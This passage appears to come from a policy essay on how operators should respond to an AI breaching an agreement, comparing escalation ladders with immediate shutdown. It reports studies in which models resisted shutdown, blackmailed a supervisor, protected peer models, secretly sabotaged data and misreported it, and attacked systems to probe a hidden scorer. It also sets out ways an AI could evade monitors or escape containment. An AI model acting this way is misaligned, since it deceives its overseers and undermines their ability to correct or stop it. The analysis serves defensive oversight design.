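It therefore makes more sense to publish the penalties and hide how the monitor works. The AI doesn't need to know which meter would catch it, because deterrence depends on how likely it thinks detection is. But it may still underestimate a hidden monitor. If the monitor catches half of all breaches but the AI believes it catches one in five, the loss the AI expects under the shutdown threat falls from 9.5 to 3.8, and a breach worth 6 becomes tempting. The operators could correct this by staging overruns on separate test systems and publishing the share that the monitor caught.

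Secrecy about how a system judges an AI can also give the AI a motive to find out. The agents in the July incident had to retrieve a hidden code from each practice target by using a particular flaw, but many of the targets were impossible to break into that way. The agents soon found a way to work out the codes without breaking in, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any code obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about it for the others.

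Those agents were trying to pass a test, not escape an agreement, and most would have had no reason to look for the scorer if their tasks had been possible. But an AI under a computing cap could investigate a hidden monitor in the same way, and it could sacrifice a few copies to do so. Operators who keep the monitor secret should therefore count attempts to probe it as breaches and say so in the published terms.

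The containing rungs are the hardest to classify. If the operators publish exactly which connections they will cut and when, a hostile AI can arrange to need none of them. But a compliant AI that has been told nothing cannot tell a temporary cut from the start of a permanent shutdown, which may give it a reason to strike first. The operators could announce that any alarm may lead to a cut, promise a maximum length unless a separate check confirms a breach, and keep the timing and technical details secret. After each false alarm, they could show the AI what they had done and why. Each disclosure would tell a hostile AI a little about the monitor, so the operators would have to change the hidden parts from time to time.

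## Would a capable AI respond to a ladder as people and states do?

A penalty deters an AI only if the AI has something to lose. The earlier calculations gave the AI a future worth 19, which is an assumption about what the AI wants. The usual argument for this assumption is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

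Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI will probably have several goals, some of which, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying on. Such an AI would lose less by being shut down, but would also need less deterring. The difficult case is an AI that is willing to break the agreement and doesn't much mind being switched off.

### Copies, successors and indifference

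An AI that wants a project finished loses little from shutdown if something else will finish it. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that its operators will replace it with a newer model, which would carry on the project 90% as well. Its loss from shutdown is then 28% of the 19 it would lose without a successor, or about 5.3. If the monitor catches half of all breaches, the expected loss from a breach is about 2.7 instead of 9.5. The operators could restore the threat by promising to train the successor to want something else, but this would also give the AI more reason to resist shutdown.

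Running several copies of an AI complicates the threat further, because how much a copy loses in a shutdown depends on what it cares about. If the operators stop every copy tomorrow, a copy that cares about what all the others are doing loses a great deal, while one that cares only about its own task and will finish it this afternoon loses nothing.

Developers can also make shutdown less final. Anthropic tells its Claude models that it will try to preserve the trained parameters of retired models, Jeremy Kahn reports in the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). That promise makes shutdown a weaker threat, but it also gives a compliant AI less reason to strike first.

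Some researchers want AIs not to care how long they run. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad reviews, trained simple agents to collect coins in a grid where pressing a button makes the game longer. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently in whatever time they had, while leaving the length of the game to chance. Thorstad compares them to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for not paying his taxes, he will be better off having kept the money. The threat of jail has no effect on him, because he ignores how paying would change his chance of going there.

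The threat of shutdown would fail in the same way. Suppose an AI earns 1 a month and expects to run for a year. A breach is worth 2, but half the time the monitor catches it and the operators shut the AI down after six months. An ordinary AI expects 12 from complying and 11 from the breach, so it complies. An AI that is neutral about how long it runs compares only runs of the same length. The breach gives it 8 instead of 6 if it runs for six months, and 14 instead of 12 if it runs for a year, so it commits the breach.

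Suppose the operators respond by cutting the AI to 1,000 chips for the last six months, and its earnings fall in proportion. The AI loses 5.4 when caught, or 2.7 on average, which is more than it gains. The neutral AI takes this loss into account because its run lasts a year either way, so this lower rung would deter it even though total shutdown would not.

However, neutrality makes an agent pass up rewards. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral agent does so only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand coins. Companies may not want to deploy such agents.

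### An AI that wants to be turned off

Conitzer's proposal goes further and makes being turned off the AI's main goal and useful work its second choice. The AI runs inside a weak barrier with an off switch just outside it, and a much stronger barrier surrounds both. A moderately capable AI can't reach the switch, so it does the work. An AI that develops a dangerous ability can use it to get past the weak barrier and turn itself off. For example, the designers might set up a public web page that shuts the AI down when it visits, so an AI that gained unrestricted internet access would go there first.

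This would make the threat of total shutdown useless as a deterrent. Under the all-or-nothing response, the AI could get itself shut down by running 200 extra chips for an afternoon. The ladder in the computing example would only delay this, since the AI could reach total shutdown by setting off four alarms. To deter breaches, the operators would have to offer shutdown as a reward for compliance and penalise a breach by keeping the AI running. Conitzer suggests something close to such a reward, a promise to shut the AI down once it has done a reasonable job.

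Conitzer acknowledges that the AI might build other AIs to make sure it stays off, or do great damage while switching itself off. People might also respond to each shutdown by restarting the AI behind a stronger barrier, until it was dangerous but still couldn't reach the switch. He gives an informal proof that nobody would create a dangerous AI under this scheme, but it depends on assumptions he calls "rather strong": that designers foresee every dangerous ability, that abilities don't jump suddenly, that the AI really pursues the goal, and that people stop building stronger AIs after the first one turns itself off.

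### Models under threat of shutdown

In most experiments on this subject, a model can avoid shutdown by misbehaving, whereas under an agreement it would avoid shutdown by behaving well. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether a model would resist a response than of whether the threat of one would deter it.

In the best-known test, from 2025, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

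Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, used a simpler set-up. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, and some still interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs.

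These models may have resisted shutdown only to finish the task. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that they act as if a hidden grader will score them on it. A follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, which Thorstad cites, fits this explanation. Three leading models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to let the shutdown happen. They also stopped when the researchers told them that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If they had feared deletion, that news should have made them resist more.

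A team that included Jannes Elstner looked for covert misconduct in four realistic settings and found almost none. The exception was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which falsified a budget in 3% of runs after working out that the cheapest option was to delete the model itself. Adding a line from a commercial browser agent's instructions raised the rate to 59%. With that line kept, the rate fell back to 3% when the model faced replacement instead of deletion. Of these tests, this one comes closest to comparing a drastic measure with a milder one, and the drastic one led to far more deceit.

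The same experiment also suggests that Becker's condition, that a higher chance of detection makes a breach less attractive, may not hold for AI. Telling the model that the user would read the spreadsheet later sometimes increased the misconduct, apparently because it drew attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. Removing a single editing tool cut the rate from 59% to 7%. A model this sensitive to its surroundings isn't consistently weighing gains against expected losses, so it may not respond to the size of a penalty under either design.

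An AI may also respond to threats against other AIs. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a study led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, gave models the job of assessing another model or managing its files, when doing the job properly would get that model shut down. All eight models protected the other model in some runs without being told to. Jeremy Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead objected openly and argued that its partner deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when a partner was present, in 31% of trials compared with 1% when it was alone.

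Some of the models Song's team tested inflated a partner's scores to keep it above the threshold for shutdown. The team doesn't know why, though role-playing is one possibility. Whatever the reason, operators who use one AI to monitor another should expect the same problem, and it may be worse when every alarm leads to total shutdown.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that newer models, at least Anthropic's, do better on the original blackmail tests. They looked for new failures and found one that resembles a response to a low rung. In a fictional AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro had twice objected to an experiment, and the project leader had restricted its right to post in the discussion. The model reasoned that the team would restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success.

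Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once in 20, and the other ten models never did, though most sometimes blocked the experiment and told the team. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced failures, and Gemini's output included a statement in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The researchers also didn't test whether the restriction caused the secrecy. Any ladder still carries a plausible risk that an AI will learn from a mild penalty to hide its next breach.

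If threats are unreliable, rewards may work better. Guive, a writer on AI safety, proposed telling a model that its parameters really will be deleted at a set time unless it escapes or admits to hidden aims, and that it will get a later reward for admitting them. One commenter replied that most of the effect would come from the reward, if the model believed in it. An AI might also have a policy of ignoring threats, so that nobody gains by making them, but still care about losing something that the agreement gives it, such as chips for its own projects.

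### Markers that both sides can see

Even if the AI minds losing chips, a ladder can keep a conflict small only when both sides recognise roughly the same steps. Schelling explained how rivals can manage this without talking. Suppose several people must each name a positive number without conferring, and they win a prize if they all name the same one. Most choose 1. The number 7 would work just as well if everyone chose it, but 1 stands out, and each person expects the others to notice that. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

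He thought that limited wars depend on focal points too. An army can stop at a river or a coastline and expect the enemy to understand that it will go no further, whereas a halt halfway across a plain looks like a pause. The line between conventional and nuclear weapons is also a focal point, because "no nuclear weapons" is a simpler rule than any limit on their number.

Goldstein, who also modelled conflict between humans and AI with Salib, argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that humans and AIs would lack most of these markers. He treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more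 than 50% likely to show restraint too. Focal points normally create that confidence.

Many restraints between states work because both sides have the same things to lose. Each army has soldiers held by the other, so each has a reason to treat its captives well. Each country has cities and civilians. An AI may have no equivalent of captured soldiers, cities or civilians, and any of its copies might be able to fight. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, so attacking them could kill the civilians humans most want to protect. Biological weapons are useless against it, and nuclear weapons may be no worse for it than other explosives. Even tit-for-tat requires each side to be able to respond in kind.

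Goldstein's remedies are mostly meant to create the missing similarities. Developers could keep civilian AIs clearly separate from military ones, or give AIs physical bodies. Governments could grant AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could stop at a border. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a list that sets a penalty for each military act. Each human city might be matched with a cluster of computers, so that both sides would know in advance what they would lose by attacking one.

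Rivals need focal points mainly when they can't settle the limits in advance, but an agreement can write down its rungs, as Szilard's list suggests. The computing cap, for example, specifies the numbers 10,000, 8,000 and 1,000. The ladder doesn't need symmetry either, as long as only the operators impose penalties, just as speeding fines work although drivers can't fine the police.

A written ladder fixes the order of the penalties but not how severe each one seems to the AI. Operators may see a day without outside connections as a mild precaution, while an AI that uses those connections to coordinate many copies may find it crippling. Retraining looks milder than shutdown to people, but it could be worse for an AI that cares most about keeping its present goals.

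Before settling the terms, the operators could ask the AI to rank the measures by how much it would mind each one, but it would have a reason to lie and claim to dread whatever it minds least. A better test is to watch what it gives up in ordinary work, such as how many chips it will trade for an hour of network access.

The written terms also don't cover what the AI might do in return. If it responds to a cut in chips by withholding work, neither side has a rule for what happens next, and they face Goldstein's problem again.

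### If the AI can climb faster

The ladder in the computing example contains only the operators' moves, but a capable AI has moves of its own.

| Operators' measure | Possible reply by the AI |
|---|---|
| Cap lowered to 8,000 chips | Withhold work that people depend on |
| Networks cut and cap lowered to 1,000 | Start a reserve copy abroad |
| Total shutdown | Carry on where the operators can't reach it |

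The outcome low on the ladder depends on who would win higher up, or in Herman Kahn's terms, on who has escalation dominance. Suppose the AI loses 2 from the cut to 8,000 chips, and that it could withhold work, at a loss of 1 to itself, until the operators restored the chips. If the operators can respond with the next rung, which takes a further 9 from the AI and leaves it no reply, the AI would lose 10 by fighting back, so it accepts the loss of 2. If a reserve abroad reduces the loss from that rung to 0.5, the AI would lose at most 1.5 by fighting back, which is less than 2, so it withholds its work. The operators may then give in, or decide not to lower the cap in the first place.

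This is a good argument for skipping any rung where the AI can win. If operators can prevail only at the top rung, they would do better to start there than to lose a contest over 2,000 chips. But if the AI can also survive total shutdown, the all-or-nothing threat is empty too.

Dominance can also shift during the agreement. Goldstein expects AI abilities to grow, sometimes in sudden jumps, and notes that a side losing ground may prefer to fight early. A ladder that the operators dominate when they sign the agreement may favour the AI a year later, even if its wording stays the same.

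Speed also favours the AI. If the operators allow a day for an explanation and the AI can act within seconds, it can make several moves before they make their next one. Automatic responses would keep up, but a false alarm could then lead to an automatic cut, a reply by the AI and another automatic cut before anyone had checked the meter. Goldstein, following Schelling, warns that faster decisions bring more mistakes.

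### A nuclear crisis between language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed record of how AI models behave on an escalation ladder. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

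On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. Payne adapted Herman Kahn's ladder into 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. The other 21 ran from diplomatic protests to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's population. The models saw a description of each option but no number or rank.

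Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would move the action up by one to three rungs. The lowest nuclear-level action was announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Only the model that had the accident knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Some models planned to exploit them, and Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, which it could use to hold on to territory.

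Threats mostly failed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and the figure fell to 18% once a model had used nuclear weapons or gone further. Models de-escalated by using less force, and none ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they took was to return to the starting positions, in 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 up from a slightly lower rung.

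The models did recognise some of Herman Kahn's thresholds without any coaching. All three treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a different kind of act. But they behaved as if the important threshold was much higher, between limited nuclear strikes and total war. This counts against the idea that shared texts give people and AIs the same focal points, because the models had learned from human writing about nuclear strategy and still stopped in a different place from human leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945.

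The few threats that worked came from models that had already carried out earlier threats, which supports Schelling's case for starting with small penalties. But credible threats alone didn't prevent escalation when Claude played itself. Both sides found each other's threats highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh.

At the lower levels of the ladder, where little was at stake, Claude also did what it had announced 84% of the time. At the middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An AI that respects the cap for a year might likewise be building a reputation for compliance that it plans to exploit once, so keeping small terms is weak evidence that it will keep large ones.

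Deadlines changed behaviour more than anything else. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them. It won 75% of games with a fixed end, often by escalating sharply near the last turn. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the nineteenth against an opponent that had come to expect restraint. An announced retirement date is also a deadline, and an AI that has complied for years may behave differently in its last month.

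The rules of the game explain part of this aggression. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. Models read in their instructions that they would lose their allies if they backed down, or that hesitation would mean annihilation. Refusing to concede was often just sensible play. Threats to destroy cities, the most drastic kind, also had little effect on the score until somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

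The models' roles in the games are also a poor match for an AI's position under the computing cap. Each model commanded a state that could retaliate on equal terms, with no agreement in force and no authority above it. By contrast, an AI facing its overseers can keep most of what it has by complying. There were also only 21 games, the models were playing characters described to them as bold or cautious, and newer models have since replaced all three models.

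A larger study suggests that models can give way when the payoffs are different. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 one-off dilemmas about matters such as military escalation and election manipulation. Some were versions of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way and both suffer most if neither does. The models made the choice that was best for the two sides together in an average of 77% of these. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which never conceded in Payne's games, did so in 91%.

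In stag hunts, which have the same structure as Goldstein's choice between limited and total war, models made the better choice only 57% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash made it in 85% of games and GPT-5.2 in 31%. Because models of the same generation differ this much, operators would have to test a ladder on the specific model the agreement covers, and test it again whenever they update that model.

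## Can the two responses be combined, and what decides the mix?

The ladder for the computing cap ends in total shutdown, so in one sense it already combines the two designs. Its designers still have to decide which measures should follow an alarm automatically, which should wait for approval, and when to skip the milder ones.

### Circuit breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases these choices on what has gone wrong. The framework covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly. (Where it would be impossible, no response can help, and people can only prepare beforehand.)

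For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures that people can reset quickly. Nuclear reactors and electricity grids have them. In one possible accident, a group of AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. The agents aren't trying to escape control, so cutting the links between them should stop the problem.

The framework prescribes escalation against adversaries, meaning AIs that intentionally undermine human control. Officials choose each measure deliberately, and more severe measures need higher-level approval. Each measure stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher borrows the escalation ladder from Kahn and Schelling, but uses it more to keep the response proportionate and settle who must approve it than to signal resolve.

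| Class | Extent of the response | For accidents | For adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting networks, denying computing power |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

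Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers in Class 2, because a false alarm could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The exception is an extreme case where people have already lost the ability to respond. Under the computing cap, 200 extra chips would barely count as Class 0. Copies on 40,000 rented chips abroad would probably belong in Class 1, since the operators can't stop them from their own data centres.

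### Accident or adversary?

The framework uses the slower response against the opponent that can best exploit a delay. Gruetzemacher describes a short window just after a capable AI escapes when people can still find the chips it depends on, because it has no backup copies yet. Suppose officials need 12 hours to approve a network cut. At the 1% hourly chance of escape used earlier, a hostile AI has about an 11% chance of getting beyond control in that time. If the cut happens automatically and officials spend the same 12 hours on the next decision, the chance is about 1%.

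The operators may also not know which case they face. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories overlap. One accident in the framework, in which AI systems across many kinds of infrastructure start to coordinate, would look like a deliberate attack. But the framework leaves out detection and verification, which operators would need to tell an accident from an attack.

The incidents of July 2026 fit neither category well. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, but they kept finding ways around restrictions. OpenAI first responded much as the framework responds to an accident, with a repair and a quick restart, and the agents were soon back on the internet. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which a configuration error had given Claude models internet access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face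 Breach*. One older model kept attacking after concluding that its target was probably real, while a newer research model stopped after concluding that it had reached a real system. An operator who saw only the first unauthorised connection could not have told the two models apart.

Gruetzemacher's distinction is therefore more useful for deciding how a response should end than how it should begin. In both cases, operators can start with an automatic measure, provided they can undo it, and then watch whether the AI adapts to the restriction. If it doesn't, a quick reset is reasonable. If it does, they should keep the measure in place until they have checked that it worked, whatever the AI's motive.

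### What stock markets do

Gruetzemacher's examples of circuit breakers include Rule 80B, which halts American stock trading when prices fall sharply. Trading normally stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The rule combines graduated pauses with a full shutdown, all of them automatic, and promises that trading will reopen. The index reached the first threshold on four days in March 2020 and never reached the second.

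China introduced a similar system in January 2016 with thresholds much closer together. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Prices passed both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. Both times, prices fell the last two percentage points within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system on the evening of 7 January.

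The usual explanation is that investors hurried to sell before a market closure could trap them, which economists call the magnet effect. The circuit breaker probably wasn't the only cause, since Chinese investors were already worried about the economy and the currency. But the narrow gap gave anyone who feared the closure very little time to wait and see.

A ladder can produce the same rush if the AI sees a severe measure coming and is still free to act. If an AI expects its next alarm to cut its connections for a month, it may hurry to deliver promised work even if it has no hostile plans, and a hostile AI may start copying itself. Designers can reduce this risk by spacing thresholds further apart, as the American rules do, and by making sure each measure leaves the AI less able to rush. Lowering the cap to 8,000 chips doesn't do this if the AI keeps all its outside connections, because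 the AI can still act on them, just as everyone may sell again after a trading pause.

### What companies do after an alert

OpenAI's rules since August 2026 come close to a mixed design, although they are not part of an agreement with AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the investigators find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The 30-minute rule described earlier then applies, and the teams should pause the activity unless they can show the alert is false.

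Sending the alert may take another 30 minutes, so an hour may pass before the pause. If the chance of escape is 1% per hour, that delay carries a 1% risk. Activity that the monitor doesn't detect is a much larger risk, as in July, when agents had internet access for 11 days before the decisive alert.

The 30-minute check could filter out many false alarms. In the earlier example of a monitor watching for 100,000 days, 9 alarms were correct and 100 were false. If the responders can clear 80 of the false ones, they pause the AI 29 times and are right 31% of the time, compared with 8.3% without the check. But a hostile AI will try to supply the innocent explanation they are looking for. If it succeeds in 3 of the 9 real cases, the check lets a third of the detected breaches through. Part of OpenAI's monitoring relies on models' written reasoning, which Forlini points out does not always reflect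 their real motives.

OpenAI is also automating more of the response. In August it described a goal of tiered responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, and promised clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve its restart. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's report on that document, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI's systems now stop work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of giving the order. So OpenAI has at least one fully automatic stop, with a narrow, easily defined trigger.

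Other companies grade their responses by how much they stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft has developed a product that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a customer's entire account. It also blocks the passwords and other credentials that the agent needs. An equivalent for the computing cap would be to stop the copies involved in an overrun before stopping the others. That works if the cause is a scheduling error, but less well if all the copies share the aim that led to the breach.

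None of these measures helps against a breach that the monitor misses. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, with 40 simulated attacks, and Axios reports that over ten trials the monitor caught 8 of them every time and missed 20 every time. A monitor that catches half of all breaches on average might have similar blind spots, and an AI that knew about them could use them repeatedly with no expected penalty under either design.

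### The AI Kill Switch Act

Despite its name, the AI Kill Switch Act describes something closer to a graduated response than an all-or-nothing shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

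The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a system from producing output, suspend particular accounts, cut off all users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring measures that vary with the severity and urgency of the risk. These include slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability, and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version.

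After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a proportionate response. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the system's trained parameters, so the system could be restarted even after a shutdown order. Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. Because the company would pay the fine, it would deter the company from ignoring the order but would not directly deter the AI.

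The bill would do little in the first hours of a breach. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary would have to consult other officials before giving an order. If a hostile AI had a 1% chance of escaping each hour, it would have about a 97% chance of escaping within 15 days. The bill's requirement to build the controls would be more useful for an automatic response.

The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied. The agents had arguably left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of adversarial testing requires, but the bill still wouldn't cover an unreleased model.

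### Three responses to one alarm

Suppose an alarm indicates that the AI is copying itself abroad. With the monitor described earlier, 9 in 109 such alarms (8.3%) are real. The operators can respond in three ways. With the hourly chances of escape used earlier, a hostile AI escapes in 1% of cases if they shut it down within an hour, 7% if they contain it while they investigate for up to three days, and 51% if they send warnings for three days.

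A wrongful shutdown costs 100. A wrongful containment costs 5, assuming the operators usually clear a false alarm within a day, and a notice costs nothing. An escape costs 10,000, which is 20 times the earlier figure for a copy abroad, because here nobody regains control. All three responses end in shutdown if the operators catch a real breach, so the comparison leaves out the cost of that shutdown. The average losses per alarm are

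shutdown: (100 × 100 + 9 × 1% × 10,000) / 109 = 100

containment first: (100 × 5 + 9 × 7% × 10,000) / 109 ≈ 62

warning first: (9 × 51% × 10,000) / 109 ≈ 421

Containing first is best, and warning first is far worse than either containment or immediate shutdown. When the loss from an escape was only 500, notices and containment were about equally good for an alarm like this one. Immediate shutdown becomes better than containment once that loss exceeds about 17,600. The next table doubles or halves one input at a time.

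| Change | Shutdown | Containment first | Warning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 62 | 421 |
| Wrongful containment costs 10 | 100 | 67 | 421 |
| Investigation takes 36 hours | 100 | 34 | 251 |
| Wrongful shutdown costs 50 | 54 | 62 | 421 |
| Escape costs 20,000 | 108 | 120 | 842 |
| Alarm is right 16.5% of the time | 100 | 120 | 842 |
| Escape risk under containment is 14% | 100 | 120 | 421 |

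The loss from containment hardly affects the choice. But doubling the loss from an escape, the accuracy of the alarm or the leakiness of the containment would make immediate shutdown the better choice, as would halving the loss from a wrongful shutdown. Nobody can estimate the loss from an escape to within a factor of two, so the result favouring containment is too sensitive to the assumptions to be relied on. The result against starting with warnings is much more robust, and no row in the table comes close to reversing it.

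The operators can rely less on these guesses by using the temporary stop described earlier. If it is as quick as a shutdown but a false alarm causes a loss of only 20, the average loss is about 27. If an escape causes a loss of 100,000, the average rises to 101, compared with 174 for permanent shutdown and 583 for containment. With these figures, the temporary stop is better than containment whenever the loss from an escape is more than about 2,800.

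A fast stop followed by a slow decision about restarting is therefore a good default for the most dangerous breaches. But containment is better if hospitals or power companies depend on the AI, because even a short stop may then cause a loss of more than 59. A stop may also miss copies of the AI. With the escape risks from the earlier example of missed copies (11% for stopping at once, 4% for a day of containment first), the temporary stop loses 109 on average and containment loses about 38, so operators who don't know where the copies are should contain the AI first.

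### Which alarms should skip the lower rungs?

The same arithmetic gives a rule for going straight to shutdown. If q is the chance that the alarm is right, immediate shutdown is better than containment when

q / (1 − q) > extra cost of a wrongful shutdown / (extra escape risk under containment × cost of an escape)

With the original figures, the right-hand side is 95 / (6% × 10,000), or about 0.16, so q has to exceed about 14%. A single alarm doesn't reach that threshold, but two together easily exceed it, even if shared faults make the pair right only 45% of the time, as in the earlier example. A second kind of evidence can therefore trigger the full stop without being perfectly independent of the first.

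Under the rule, shutdown is never the better response to 200 extra chips, because containing the AI first gives it little chance to do anything irreversible. The choice should depend on whether a breach would take away the operators' later options. The AI Kill Switch Act has a useful starting list of such acts, including sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to the AI's own trained parameters. For the computing cap, the item on hiding actions needs narrower wording. An AI that mislabels a few idle chips has technically hidden something, and shutting it down completely for that would bring back the worst feature of the all-or-nothing response.

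Silence from the monitor could also count as an alarm. Otherwise an AI could avoid every response by disabling the monitor first. Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should disconnect the AI by default if something compromises the breaker itself. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a hardware version in which AI chips run only while they have valid authorisation. But monitors also break down for ordinary reasons, so silence should lead to a temporary stop and never directly to permanent shutdown.

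The terms can also fix the final penalty in advance. The AI would know that a confirmed copy abroad leads to shutdown with no promise of a restart, and that an unconfirmed alarm leads only to a stop. This reserves the severe threat for the breach that most needs deterring, and the threat is easier to believe than one to shut the AI down over every alarm.

### Who can halt the response?

Someone has to be able to stop the response when the alarm is clearly false, but a hostile AI can try to persuade anyone with that power. Suppose five people are authorized to cancel a containment measure, and the AI has a 10% chance of misleading any one of them. If one signature is enough, the AI has a 41% chance of getting the measure cancelled. If two people must sign, the chance falls to about 8%. The real difference will probably be smaller, because an explanation that fools one colleague is likely to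 fool another.

The two signatures should come from people who have looked at different evidence. One might check billing records from the chip-rental firm while the other inspects the data centre. Neither should be responsible for the work the containment has interrupted, for the same reason governments hesitated to trigger the sanctions on Iran. An AI from the same family shouldn't have a vote either, because models in Song's experiments protected one another from shutdown.

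Starting a reversible measure should need less authority than cancelling it, because stopping the AI by mistake loses a few hours of work, while wrongly cancelling the stop may mean losing control of the AI. Making a shutdown permanent most needs senior approval, and Gruetzemacher's rule that authority should rise with severity applies to that step. But if the terms require permanent shutdown after a confirmed breach, officials should decide only whether the evidence meets the standard. If they can also reconsider the penalty, the AI has reason to doubt that they will impose it.

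### How long should each measure last?

A penalty such as a lower cap should end on a fixed date, since its purpose is to take more from the AI than it gained from the breach. A containment measure should end when the operators have found out what happened, or at a deadline if they haven't.

Comparing the expected losses gives a rough deadline. Each hour of containment adds about 0.8 to the expected loss, because a hostile AI has another chance to escape. After about 123 hours, or five days, the operators would have done better to shut the AI down at once. If the alarm were right 12% of the time instead of 8.3%, the limit would be about 83 hours. Better containment that cut the hourly chance of escape to 0.01% would extend the limit to seven weeks, though by then the loss from keeping a compliant AI cut off would matter much more than it does in this calculation.

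If the deadline passes without an answer, moving to a temporary stop is safer than ending the containment automatically. An AI that could regain its connections by waiting would have a reason to obstruct the investigation. The operators should publish a maximum length for that stop too.

### The way back

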